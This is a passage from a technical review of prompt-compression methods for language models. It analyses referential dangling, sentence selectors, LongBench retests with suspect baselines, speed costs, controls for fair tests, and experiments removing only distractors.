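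To list customers with unpaid invoices, for instance, the model needs both the customer table and the invoice table. If the reranker drops one, the other may be useless for the query even though it is intact. At equal compression, deleting tokens inside the definitions led to significantly lower accuracy than keeping whole definitions, presumably because a query fails if it uses a column name that the compressor has damaged.

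In August 2026, Hu and colleagues named this kind of failure in ordinary text "referential dangling". A compressor keeps a relevant sentence but deletes something the reader needs to interpret or use it. In one example, it deleted the birthplace that connected Tim DuBois with McDonald County, and the model replied "I don't know". Another example asks for the county where the performer of the song "Cowpoke" was born. The compressor kept a sentence about the song and one placing the town of Tioga in Grayson County, but it deleted the sentence between them, which said that Gene Autry, born in Tioga, recorded the song. Grayson County was still in the prompt, but the model replied that it could not determine the answer.

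This happens because most compressors score each piece of text separately and keep the highest-scoring pieces. In the earlier bonus example, suppose the bonus clause scores 0.9, a memo about last year's bonuses scores 0.7, and the definition of a "service year" scores 0.5. If there is room for two, the compressor keeps the clause and the memo, although the clause cannot be applied without the definition. Hu and colleagues use a similar three-sentence case to prove that adding up separate scores cannot guarantee a complete set of evidence, even when a complete set would fit.

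They then measured how often this happened with six compressors, on 184 HotpotQA questions at about 3.3x compression. The rate is the share of questions for which the compressor kept the sentence with the answer but not the one that connects it to the question:

| Compressor | What it keeps | Sees the question | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Blocks of text | Yes | 32.1% |
| PartPrompt | Grammatical phrases | No | 47.8% |
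| Selective Context | Surprising tokens | No | 51.6% |
| LLMLingua-2 | Words its classifier rates as important | No | 56.0% |
| DAC | Tokens that receive high attention | No | 58.7% |
| LongLLMLingua | Sentences with low perplexity | Yes | 59.8% |

Selecting whole blocks therefore separated the facts less often than deleting tokens did, which is the advantage *BEAVER* (2026) claims for keeping text in coherent segments. But BEAVER also takes the question as input, and three of the token-deleting methods don't, so keeping whole blocks may not be the only reason for the difference. LongLLMLingua's figure is hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues describe a setup that keeps the least surprising sentences, whereas the method normally ranks documents by how well they predict the question.

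The rate depends strongly on how much the compressor deletes. On a larger HotpotQA sample, Beaver's rate was 6.3% at 1.4x compression and 53.5% at 5x. The connecting sentences had higher relevance scores on average than the sentences with the answers, so low scores don't explain the losses. One possible reason is that Beaver scores blocks of 64 tokens, so it can delete a highly relevant sentence along with less relevant neighbors.

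Hu and colleagues also separated the effect of content from the effect of length. For the affected questions, they restored the missing paragraph and removed at least as many tokens of text that wasn't evidence. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 57.5% on HotpotQA, from 9.7% to 40.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 14.7% to 49.0% on MuSiQue. The new prompts were no longer than the old ones, so the gains of about 30 points came from the change in content. Missing paragraphs can also lower the accuracy of stronger models. GLM-5.2 scored 69.5% on affected MuSiQue questions and 93.7% when the prompt contained both necessary paragraphs.

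In practice, nobody has labels showing which paragraph is missing. The proposed repair therefore searches the deleted text for sentences that first mention a name found in the kept text. A small classifier ranks these sentences by whether a kept sentence depends on them, and the program restores up to three. The restored sentences added about 40 tokens per question and raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 300 HotpotQA questions from 56.7% to 61.3%.

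Restoring the same number of random sentences raised accuracy to 58.7%, and the gap between the two results could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The repair added only half a point on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and its gains with three other compressors were not statistically significant. Hu and colleagues did not compare any of these prompts with the full input, so the repair has not yet been shown to make compressed prompts work better than full ones.

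### Sentence selection in 2026

A compressor can avoid some of these losses by processing all the sentences together. In *EffComp* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026), a reranker first cuts 30 retrieved documents to ten. A small classifier then processes the question and all the remaining sentences at once and selects which to keep.

The classifier was first trained to keep sentences that contain the answer, and it kept 75.8% of the sentences that HotpotQA marks as necessary. In further training, it was rewarded when the final model answered correctly, and rewarded more if the text was also shorter. This raised the share to 91.1%, because the classifier learned to keep sentences that connect the question to the answer. Even at that rate, if each sentence is kept independently, the classifier would keep both sentences needed for a two-sentence question only about 83% of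 the time.

Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, answered questions from the compressed documents. These are the percentages of answers that contained the reference answer:

| Prompt | Compression | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 documents | none | 34.6 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 77.4 |
| Ten documents chosen by a reranker | 3x | 35.2 | 23.8 | 29.6 | 79.9 |
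| EffComp, sentences from those ten | 14x to 50x | 36.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 79.5 |
| EffComp, sentences from all 30 | 10x to 33x | 37.4 | 28.9 | 31.1 | 78.9 |
| LongLLMLingua | 5x | 31.8 | 21.8 | 25.7 | 78.4 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 5x | 25.0 | 19.8 | 23.8 | 72.9 |

Selecting sentences from all 30 documents scored about the same as the full input or slightly better, with at most a tenth of the tokens. LLMLingua-2 lost 4.5 to 9.6 points although it kept far more text. Part of EffComp's advantage may come from its training, which used HotpotQA questions and Gemma's own answers. Both RECOMP compressors, which shortened the input at least 29-fold, scored below the full input on all four datasets.

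On 2WikiMultiHopQA, dropping whole documents did the damage. The reranker alone lowered the score by 5.3 points at only 3x compression, while choosing sentences from all 30 documents lowered it by 0.2 points at almost 12x. Selecting larger units of text is therefore not always safer. Removing a document removes every connecting fact in it, while a sentence selector can keep one line from an otherwise irrelevant document.

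Tungsununtham and colleagues also tested larger commercial models on 500 HotpotQA questions. GPT-4o mini scored 35.8% on the full documents and 36.2% on sentences selected from all 30 of them, a difference of two questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 28.0% to 45.0% at 43.6x compression, which would be a very large gain for a fairly recent model.

Claude's full-input score is suspiciously low, however, because GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, scored higher. Every compressor also raised Claude's score, even LLMLingua-2, which lowered GPT-4o mini's by 5.4 points. Perhaps Claude often replied that the full documents did not contain the answer, but answered from memory when it received only fragments. A score without any documents would help check this, but Tungsununtham and colleagues don't report one for either model.

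Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, describe CORE, a sentence selector light enough to run on a phone. It guesses what kind of name or date the question asks for, finds sentences that contain one, and prefers those close to sentences that resemble the question. They limited prompts to 2,000 tokens and averaged the scores over six LongBench question-answering sets:

| Model | Full input | CORE | LLMLingua-2 | LongLLMLingua |
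|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 24.01 | 27.56 | 21.22 | 22.65 |
| LongChat-1.5-7B | 24.98 | 27.93 | 20.69 | 19.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.44 | 35.25 | 30.00 | 28.51 |

CORE beat token deletion on average with all three models, and this time LongLLMLingua used a compressor with 7 billion parameters. But CORE beat the full input only with the two weaker models. One of them, LLaMA2-7B, can hold only 4,000 tokens, so most of the text in the longer inputs didn't fit. Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest of the three, scored eight points lower on average with CORE than with the full input, and did worse on every dataset.

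Qasper is an exception to the averages. Its papers are short enough that a 2,000-token limit compresses them only about 2.5x, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.20 with LLMLingua-2 and 36.62 with CORE, compared with 43.67 on the full input. A poor rule for choosing what to remove can outweigh the benefit of a good unit of removal. Questions about research papers often ask about methods or reasons, and CORE may discard the relevant sentences because they contain no suitable name or date.

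### Which unit suits which task

For questions with specific answers, keeping sentences or short passages works best in most of these tests. A sentence is usually the smallest piece of text that still includes who did what and under what condition. When the answer depends on several facts, the compressor should also keep the sentences that connect them, by compressing less or selecting sentences jointly.

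Token deletion compares best with keeping whole passages when the task is summarization. Using Mixtral at higher compression, Jha and colleagues got better summaries of government reports and meetings when they kept more passages and deleted a fifth of the tokens than when they kept fewer passages whole. Compressed inputs produced only slightly better summaries than the full input, so compression here mainly saves tokens.

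Documents that repeat the same kind of detail need a narrow selection. In *SAGE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) select windows, which are continuous stretches of text, by how much attention a small model gives them when it reads the question. They subtract the attention produced by an unrelated question, so that text that attracts attention whatever the question, such as headings, doesn't use up the space. When they asked for a company's ZIP code in regulatory notices, accuracy was highest with the smallest selections and fell as they added windows, which brought in rival ZIP codes that the ranking had kept out of the smaller selections.

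In tables, the natural unit to keep or delete is a row, provided the column headers stay. On 515 questions about airline tables, Wang and colleagues' method scored 0.87 with about half the rows and 0.88 with all of them, so deleting rows preserved accuracy but did not improve it. They report no full-input baseline for their tests on ordinary text.

Deleting tokens is riskiest in instructions, because one missing word can change the task. *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (2026) reports tests of two compressors on business conversations, with half of the tokens removed. LLMLingua-2, applied to the whole prompt, scored below 50% throughout. Selective Context, applied only to the worked examples, fell from 71.4% to 62.1% as the number of examples grew. Rewriting the examples as explicit instructions gave stable or rising scores, so for this kind of text, careful rewriting is a better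 way to save tokens than deletion.

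## Compressors retested on LongBench

Two groups that had not built any of the main compressors retested them on LongBench and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* that moderate compression improves answers on long inputs, but compression lowers performance on short ones. In April 2026, Kummer and colleagues reported that models with large context windows lost accuracy on document questions with compression. Much of the conflict comes from the 2025 study's scores on uncompressed prompts, which were far too low.

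### Gains on long inputs, losses on short ones

Zhang and colleagues tested six compressors on 13 datasets. Four were Selective Context, LLMLingua, LongLLMLingua and LLMLingua-2. The other two are older. KiS (2021) rewrites text in simpler words, and SCRL (2022) is a small model that learned by reinforcement learning which words to delete. The researchers removed half of the text when a method let them choose how much to remove. They also tested deleting half of the words at random, a control that most studies leave out.

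Many of their tests asked for a summary or a reconstruction of the original prompt. Like the original tests of Selective Context, those can't reveal an improvement, but the question-answering tests can. These are the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku:

| Prompt | GSM8K | Boolean expressions | Causal judgement | Web of Lies | LongBench, one document | LongBench, several documents | LongBench, few-shot | LongBench, synthetic |
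|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.337 | 0.516 | 0.648 | 0.556 | 0.149 | 0.095 | 0.334 | 0.174 |
| Random deletion | 0.030 | 0.468 | 0.556 | 0.532 | 0.146 | 0.108 | 0.356 | 0.192 |
| KiS | 0.149 | 0.576 | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.118 | 0.092 | 0.312 | 0.166 |
| SCRL | 0.218 | 0.464 | 0.472 | 0.556 | 0.214 | 0.302 | 0.378 | 0.176 |
| Selective Context | 0.179 | 0.480 | 0.616 | 0.552 | 0.185 | 0.101 | 0.412 | 0.288 |
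| LLMLingua | 0.297 | 0.528 | 0.504 | 0.536 | 0.286 | 0.319 | 0.620 | 0.128 |
| LongLLMLingua | 0.218 | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.492 | 0.301 | 0.334 | 0.640 | 0.582 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.220 | 0.484 | 0.584 | 0.520 | 0.223 | 0.312 | 0.632 | 0.210 |

Every compressor lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and random deletion reduced it almost to zero. This is expected, since a short arithmetic problem has few unnecessary words.

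The next three columns are short reasoning tasks from BBH, and they are much less informative. Each task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.5. On Boolean expressions and Web of Lies, every score is between 0.46 and 0.58. All 24 scores in these columns are multiples of 0.004, which suggests that each comes from 250 answers. The standard error would then be about three points, so KiS's gain on Boolean expressions and most of the losses could be noise.

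The LongBench scores look like strong evidence for compression. LongLLMLingua doubled the score on questions about one document and more than tripled it on questions about several. Zhang and colleagues suggest that moderate compression may help a model pick out and retain critical information. As they deleted more tokens from long inputs, the scores first rose and then fell.

### An uncompressed baseline that is too low

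The models scored about the same on LongBench with half of the words deleted at random as with the full text, and slightly higher in three of the four columns. Random deletion should do a lot of damage, because it leaves a two-word name intact only a quarter of the time and garbles the sentences around it. If it barely changes the scores, the models can't have been getting much from the full documents either.

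An earlier paper from the same group helps to locate the problem. Li, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *PCToolkit*, presented the software that the 2025 study later extended, and tested LLMLingua and LongLLMLingua on LongBench with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They published no uncompressed LongBench scores, but the LongLLMLingua paper did. Here are the scores side by side, in percent:

| Prompt | Tested by | One document | Several documents | Few-shot | Synthetic |
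|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | Jiang and colleagues | 39.7 | 38.7 | 67.0 | 37.8 |
| Uncompressed | Zhang and colleagues | 14.9 | 9.5 | 33.4 | 17.4 |
| LLMLingua, about 3x | Li and colleagues | 30 | 34 | 63 | 11 |
| LLMLingua, 2x | Zhang and colleagues | 28.6 | 31.9 | 62.0 | 12.8 |
| LongLLMLingua, about 3x | Li and colleagues | 41 | 39 | 63 | 75 |
| LongLLMLingua, 2x | Zhang and colleagues | 30.1 | 33.4 | 64.0 | 58.2 |

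The two LLMLingua rows agree to within about two points, but the two uncompressed rows differ by a factor of two to four. LLMLingua-2's score of 0.210 on synthetic tasks also almost exactly matches the score its developers reported with GPT-3.5-Turbo at 3x compression. So the compressed prompts in the 2025 study mostly gave ordinary scores, and something went wrong with the uncompressed ones.

The choice of baseline decides whether compression appears to help. LLMLingua's score of 31.9 on questions about several documents is 22 points above the 2025 baseline but 7 points below the published one. Against the published baseline, LongLLMLingua would keep its gain only on the synthetic tasks. The comparison is rough because the 2025 scores are averages over three models, while the published baseline is for GPT-3.5-Turbo alone. But the other two models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are newer,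 and it would be odd if including them cut the average by three quarters.

The cause of the low scores is unclear. One possible cause is truncation, in which software cuts off whatever exceeds a limit. The models' own context windows can't have caused much truncation, since the average LongBench input has about 10,000 tokens, while GPT-3.5-turbo could take about 16,000 and the other two models well over 100,000. The test software would have had to impose a much lower limit, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention one in their description of the setup.

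The form of the answers is another candidate. LongBench scores most document questions by F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with a short reference. If an answer of a words contains all r words of the reference, then

F1 = 2r / (a + r)

An answer that exactly matches a three-word reference scores 1, but a 57-word answer containing the same three words scores 6/60, or 0.10. Over a sample of 1,000 questions, the three models' answers to uncompressed prompts averaged 57, 75 and 125 words. Answers of that length would score about 0.07 on average even if all were correct, which is close to the 0.095 in the table.

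However, the average answer length barely changed with compression, and answers that long could not have scored LongLLMLingua's 0.334. The answers to compressed LongBench prompts must therefore have been much shorter than the average over those 1,000 questions. Perhaps the models gave long explanations after full prompts and brief answers after compressed ones, in which case the test measured the form of the answer. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues don't report answer lengths for LongBench separately or describe the answer format they asked for.

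Low baselines also affect the short tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study. *Compression Method Matters* (Johnson, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini solved 80% of GSM8K problems with uncompressed prompts. If it did as well for Zhang and colleagues, the other two models must have averaged about 11% to bring the three-model mean down to 0.337. On Web of Lies, the 2024 toolkit paper reported 0.89 without compression and between 0.31 and 0.62 with it. The uncompressed score in the 2025 study was only 0.556, barely above guessing, so compression had little room to lower it.

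Zhang and colleagues removed common words such as "the" and "a" one at a time and report that this affected long-context answers more than short ones. That is hard to reconcile with the LongBench results, where randomly deleting half of all words left the long-context scores unchanged.

The study is more useful where its baseline results are normal. On OK-VQA, a set of questions about images, the full text prompt scored 0.758, random deletion 0.498 and the best compressor 0.754. No compressor beat the full prompt on any of the three image tests. The comparisons between compressors are also still valid, at least roughly, because the study tested them all under the same conditions. LongLLMLingua, the only compressor that uses the question, came first in all four LongBench columns.

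### Fewer answers with unsupported statements, but worse ones

Zhang and colleagues also checked answers by hand for unsupported statements, which they call hallucinations. For each kind of task and each compressor, they examined 120 answers, 40 from each model, and calculated two rates. The macro rate is the share of answers that contain at least one unsupported statement. The micro rate is the share of statements in each answer that are unsupported, averaged over all answers. An answer with one unsupported statement out of four counts as 1 in the macro rate and 0.25 in the micro rate.

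They conclude that every compressor increased hallucination. That holds for summaries and short questions, where both rates rose with all six methods. It doesn't hold for long questions, where the two rates moved in opposite directions for LongLLMLingua, LLMLingua-2 and LLMLingua:

| Prompt, long questions | Answers with any unsupported statement | Unsupported share, averaged over all answers | Unsupported share within the affected answers |
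|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.33 | 0.08 | 24% |
| LongLLMLingua | 0.24 | 0.12 | 50% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 52% |
| LLMLingua | 0.31 | 0.15 | 48% |
| Selective Context | 0.34 | 0.17 | 50% |
| Random deletion | 0.65 | 0.48 | 74% |

The last column is the micro rate divided by the macro rate. With LongLLMLingua, fewer answers had a problem, but in those that did, about half of the statements were unsupported instead of a quarter. This may be because the model rarely errs when the compressor keeps the evidence, but makes up most of the answer when the evidence is lost. Zhang and colleagues did find that lost information was the main trigger, as models filled gaps in incomplete sentences with invented content.

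Which rate matters depends on the use. Someone who acts on a single answer mostly wants to know how likely it is to contain an error, while an editor who checks every statement cares more about how many errors there are to correct.

The fall from 0.33 to 0.24 is also only about 11 answers out of 120. If the two samples were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The 0.33 may be higher than normal, because the answers in the first row came from the same kind of uncompressed prompts that produced the strangely low LongBench scores.

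Compression can also change a text's meaning, which Zhang and colleagues count as a separate cause. In one prompt they printed, a motion detector goes off if "at least one person" appears in a room. The compressed version omitted "at least", and GPT-4o-mini then explained that the detector had reacted to two people being there at the same time, which the original did not require.

### Larger windows, lower scores

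Kummer and colleagues tested only LLMLingua-2 for answer quality, because it was the most practical compressor in their speed tests. They shortened LongBench prompts to 3,000 tokens, an average compression of about 3.7x, and gave them to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They report in their abstract that quality remained statistically unchanged for summaries, code and question answering, but the results by task are less favorable.

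On questions about one document, Mistral 7B scored about the same or slightly better, while the models with larger context windows got worse. On a Chinese set of such questions, scores dropped to roughly 75% of their uncompressed level. LLMLingua-2 learned to delete words from transcripts of English meetings, so a loss in Chinese is not surprising. The pattern was the same on questions about several documents, but with smaller losses and a few slight gains, mostly for Mistral.

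Compression sharply reduced accuracy on some of the synthetic tasks. In passage counting, where the model must count the different passages in the prompt, accuracy fell from just under 20% to below 4.5%. In passage retrieval, the paragraph-matching task that LongLLMLingua's ranker nearly solves in advance, the stronger models did well on the full prompts. But LLMLingua-2 brought accuracy below 50% in some cases because it deleted the paragraph numbers, which the model has to give as its answer.

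On the few-shot tasks TREC and LSHT, where the worked examples show the model which categories to use, scores fell by up to 52%, probably because the compressor had removed the words that marked each category. On TriviaQA and SAMSum, which are also few-shot tasks, the loss was minor. But Kummer and colleagues found that the model scored the same on these two tasks with no examples as with the full set, so compressing the examples could hardly have lowered its scores.

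The results for code completion were similar. In one dataset, LLMLingua-2 shortened the related code snippets but left the unfinished code intact, and performance seemed stable. It was also stable without any snippets. The other code dataset was compressed only 1.4x, yet the completions became noticeably less similar to the reference code.

Compression affected summarization least, with scores stable at up to 5.7x. MultiNews, one of the summarization datasets, should not count toward that result because its inputs average fewer than 3,000 tokens and many of its prompts were not compressed.

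### Truncation as a competing compressor

Mistral's results need a different explanation from the other models' results. Mistral can take only 8,000 tokens, so the software had cut its longer uncompressed prompts to fit. Kummer and colleagues think this is probably why compression did not harm its performance.

The average lengths of the datasets, as *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* lists them, show how much Mistral was missing.

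That 2025 paper lists average input lengths of 3,619 words for Qasper, 9,151 for HotpotQA, 11,214 for MuSiQue and 18,409 for NarrativeQA. Kummer and colleagues put NarrativeQA at about 30,000 tokens, or 1.6 tokens per word. At that ratio, 8,000 tokens hold roughly 4,900 words. The average Qasper paper fits within that length, but the average HotpotQA input loses almost half of its text and the average NarrativeQA story nearly three quarters.

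Truncation is also a way of compressing a prompt, so the comparison for Mistral is between two compressors, as it was for LongLLMLingua's large gain on LooGLE. Truncation is a poor compressor because it cuts text regardless of content. If a fact is equally likely to be anywhere in an average HotpotQA input, truncation keeps it 54% of the time, and it keeps both of two independently placed facts 29% of the time. LLMLingua-2 doesn't have to be a good compressor to match that, since it can draw on the whole text.

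### Little or no gain in speed

Compression saves time only if compressing the prompt takes less time than the model saves by reading a shorter one. Kummer and colleagues measured both times in more than 30,000 runs. On an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU, LLMLingua took up to 21 seconds to compress prompts of 48,000 tokens, and LLMLingua-2 took just under 3 seconds.

They then timed how long a model took to produce the first token of its answer, including the time for compression. Compression can help most here, because a shorter prompt does not make the model write the rest of the answer faster. The result depended mainly on the software that ran the model. With Hugging Face Transformers, a general-purpose library, Mistral 7B produced its first token three to four times as fast when prompts of more than 2,000 tokens were compressed at least 5x. With vLLM, which is built for serving models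 efficiently, most of that advantage disappeared, and compression generally made the whole process slower on prompts of up to 4,000 tokens. The largest speedup for Llama 3.1 70B on vLLM was 1.4x, on 16,000-token prompts.

Kummer and colleagues found no reliable improvement with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which they accessed through OpenAI's commercial service. Compressing long prompts often more than doubled the waiting time. The researchers infer that such services already process input very efficiently.

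This weakens the economic case for compression for anyone who runs a model on their own hardware, where GPU time is most of the cost. Customers of a commercial service still pay for fewer input tokens, but they may have to wait longer and need a machine to run the compressor.

LLMLingua also often missed its target length. On prompts of more than 8,000 tokens, the share of text it kept was off by more than 15 percentage points, so a request to keep half could leave less than 35% or more than 65%. LLMLingua-2 stayed close to its target. Tests that report only the target length, like those by Zhang and colleagues, may therefore compare prompts of quite different lengths.

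### How compression changes the length of answers

In the 2025 study, compression hardly changed the average length of answers. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini wrote up to 6% more after every kind of compression, and Claude 3 Haiku wrote up to 3% less. Individual answers varied more. When asked whether a boy had caused a computer to crash, GPT-3.5-turbo used 56 words with the full story and 97 with the compressed one.

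Two studies from 2026 found larger effects with short instructions. Johnson and Lee tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a task-management system and found that its answers shrank to 86% of their usual length when the prompt kept 80% of its tokens, and to 72% when it kept 50%. When the prompt kept only 20%, the answers were 103% of their usual length. Johnson and Lee suggest that a model writes more once the prompt no longer makes the task clear. Their figures don't measure whether the shorter answers were as good.

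Johnson also tested a much cruder method, keeping only the first 30% of the words. Answers became 1.9 times as long with GPT-4o-mini, 4.8 times with Mistral-Large and 17.8 times with DeepSeek-Chat, averaged over two sets of programming tasks and GSM8K. The increase was most extreme on MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks whose prompts all open with the same request for a Python function. The cut left that opening and removed the task. DeepSeek's answers went from 18 tokens to 1,020 on average, and most of them reached the 1,024-token limit.

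The accuracy figures from this experiment are hard to believe. GPT-4o-mini reportedly wrote correct code for 75% of the MBPP tasks after the cut, down from 85% before it. If the task was missing, the model would have received nearly the same prompt every time and could not have known which function to write. Either the cut was milder than Johnson describes or the scores are wrong, and the answer lengths are doubtful too because they come from the same runs. At most, the experiment suggests that answers can get much longer when a compressor deletes the instruction, which a reasonable compressor would try to avoid.

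### Controls for a fair test

A fair test of whether compression raises accuracy needs an uncompressed prompt that fits in the model's window, with the same answer format and length limit as the compressed one. The uncompressed prompt's score should also be close to what others have published for the same model. If some documents are too long, researchers can report separate results for those that fit. For example, Mistral's results on Qasper would be better evidence about compression than its results on NarrativeQA.

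Randomly deleting text to match the compressed prompt's length shows whether the compressor's choices matter. It also tests the baseline, as it did in the 2025 study, because a score that holds steady when half the words are removed can't depend much on the text. For a compressor that keeps whole passages, the fair control is to keep random passages, since keeping random words breaks up sentences and almost any selector would do better.

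Judging small differences also requires repeating the uncompressed run. Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4o-mini's answers before and after a cleanup of spaces and punctuation that removed less than 1% of the tokens. Even with randomness set to zero, the two sets of answers had a BERTScore similarity of 0.978, where identical answers would score 1. Deleting common function words, which removed about 30% of the tokens, gave a score of 0.913. That is 0.087 below a perfect score, but only 0.065 below the score for the trivial cleanup.

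The remaining control is to ask the questions with no documents attached. Kummer and colleagues did the equivalent for worked examples and code snippets, and found that in several apparently successful cases of compression, the model didn't need the text at all. Neither group reports such scores for LongBench's document questions. These scores would be especially informative for the 2025 study. If the three models score about 0.1 with no documents, the full prompts were contributing almost nothing, and the reported gains show only that the compressed prompts got some of the text through to the model.

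## What perfect removal of distractors gains on 2026 models

Most of the compressors in the earlier tests lost some evidence, so their results may be weak either because the compressors pick out distractors badly or because removing distractors doesn't help much even when done well. One way to tell is to delete only text that is certain not to be evidence. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, in order of increasing size, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

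Arjmandi shortened the same prompts in two ways. Blind removal keeps the beginning and end of a prompt and cuts the middle, whatever it contains. Distractor-only removal keeps everything a program marked as evidence and cuts only from the rest. Each method reduced the prompts to 75%, 50% and 25% (4x compression) of their original length. The models answered the same questions at every length, so a change in score can't come from easier or harder questions.

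### How the program identified evidence

Evidence is much easier to mark with certainty in an artificial test, where the structure of the data determines the answer. Arjmandi used three such tests, and a fourth as a control.

BABILong scatters simple statements through the text of old books. The statements might be that Mary went to the kitchen, John picked up the milk and Mary went to the garden, and the model has to work out where Mary is. The statements use only four names, six places, three objects and a short list of verbs, so a program can find them all by their wording. The program kept every statement and removed some of the book text between them. Each of the 240 questions requires one, two or three statements, and the prompts either contain no book text or are about 2,000, 8,000 or 32,000 tokens long.

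GraphWalks gives the model a long list of one-way links between nodes. The model must start at one node, follow the links for a set number of steps and list the nodes it finds. Suppose the list contains A→B, B→C and D→E, and the search takes two steps from A. The first two links are evidence, and the third is a distractor because the search never reaches D. The program ran each search itself and kept every link that starts at a node the search could reach. Arjmandi used the shortened lists to recompute the answers to all 550 GraphWalks questions in the dataset, and every answer was still correct. The models were tested on 50 of these questions.

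In MRCR v2, the input is a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times. The user might ask for a story about a lighthouse four times, among many other requests, and the model then has to reproduce the third story. The program would keep the opening message, the four requests and their stories, and the final question, and drop other exchanges. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the original, again over 50 samples.

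The task in Oolong is to find the most or least common label in a list of items. Every item counts toward the answer, so the list contains no distractors. Arjmandi therefore removed items in the same way in both versions and recalculated the correct answer for the remaining items. This makes Oolong a control, because distractor-only removal should have no advantage on it.

### Lost evidence costs far more than distractors do

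These are the changes in score at 4x compression, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Removal | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | Blind | −0.138 | −0.175 | −0.433 | −0.613 |
| BABILong | Distractors only | +0.083 | +0.104 | +0.008 | +0.017 |
| GraphWalks | Blind | −0.352 | −0.427 | −0.407 | −0.397 |
| GraphWalks | Distractors only | +0.083 | 0.000 | −0.041 | +0.040 |
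| MRCR v2 | Blind | −0.088 | −0.655 | −0.565 | not tested |
| MRCR v2 | Distractors only | +0.198 | −0.112 | −0.060 | not tested |
| Oolong | Blind | −0.055 | 0.000 | −0.045 | not tested |
| Oolong | Same removal, second run | −0.045 | +0.018 | +0.027 | not tested |

Only three of the changes from removing only the distractors are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku and Sonnet gain on BABILong, and Sonnet loses on MRCR v2.

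Blind removal did so much harm because it usually deleted evidence. At 4x compression, the GraphWalks answer still followed from the remaining links in only 26% of samples, and the requested MRCR response also survived in 26%. On BABILong, blind removal deleted at least one statement in 238 of the 240 prompts. This count overstates how often it deleted needed evidence, because no question needs more than three of the statements, but scores still fell steeply. The stronger models lost more points on BABILong mainly because they started with higher scores. As a proportion of the original score, the losses were more similar, between 53% and 70%.

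Keeping the evidence added 63 points to GPT-5.5's BABILong score, while removing distractors added less than two. Arjmandi concludes that studies of input length that cut text from the middle mostly measure how often the evidence survives the cut.

The Oolong results agree between the two versions, as expected if both removed the same items. They are more useful as a measure of chance variation. Opus lost 0.045 in one run and gained 0.027 in the other, so chance alone can produce a seven-point difference, even with 110 questions. Scores also stayed flat when the lists shrank to a quarter of their length, which doesn't support the idea that shorter input makes counting easier.

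### Small gains and low scores

On BABILong, distractor-only removal produced these average scores:

| Model | Full input | 75% kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.279 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.325 | 0.317 | 0.358 | 0.429 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.725 | 0.717 | 0.713 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.950 |

Deleting half of the text hardly helped any model. All of Haiku's gain and most of Sonnet's came from the last cut, from 50% to 25% of the original text. GPT-3.5-Turbo's largest gain in 2023 also came from removing the last nine distracting passages.

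Haiku answered 20 more questions correctly at 4x compression than on the full input, and Sonnet answered 25 more. A quarter of the BABILong questions have no book text, so distractor-only removal had nothing to delete from them. If the scores on those 60 questions stayed the same, the gains on the other 180 were about 11 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for Sonnet. Blind removal deleted only statements from the 60 prompts without book text, so its average losses are larger than they would be on long prompts alone.

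Opus gained only two correct answers and GPT-5.5 four. Arjmandi ran the same uncut prompts twice, once for each method, and the number of correct answers differed by two for Opus and three for GPT-5.5. The gains of these two stronger models are therefore about the size of the variation between runs.

Haiku got only 47 of the 240 questions right on the full input, so it must have missed at least 13 of the 60 that contained no book text. Distracting books can't explain those errors. The scoring is a more likely cause. It required the first line of the answer to match the expected answer exactly, apart from small differences that the software removed. A model that wrote "Mary is in the garden" instead of "garden" may have been marked wrong. If Haiku gave more answers in the expected form when the prompt was shorter, some of its gain would have little to do with finding or understanding the evidence.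 The same could be true of Sonnet.

The test settings also differed between models. The three Claude models could write at most 256 tokens per BABILong answer, while GPT-5.5 could write 2,048 because its reasoning counted toward the limit. The higher limit may explain part of GPT-5.5's lead over Opus. Haiku and Sonnet ran with randomness set to zero, but Opus and GPT-5.5 did not accept that setting.

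On GraphWalks, Sonnet and Opus scored close to 0.70 with the full lists, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower. Removing the distractors changed none of the three scores much. For Sonnet, the statistical test found essentially no change on any question. It may have failed about 15 of the 50 questions for a reason unrelated to length, such as the limit of 4,096 output tokens or the way the software scored certain answers. Compression could not have fixed such errors. Haiku's gain of 0.083 is uncertain, because Haiku scored 0.538 on the full lists in the run used for comparison and 0.582 in the other run. Measured from the higher score, the gain would be 0.039.

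### Why Sonnet lost accuracy with the evidence intact

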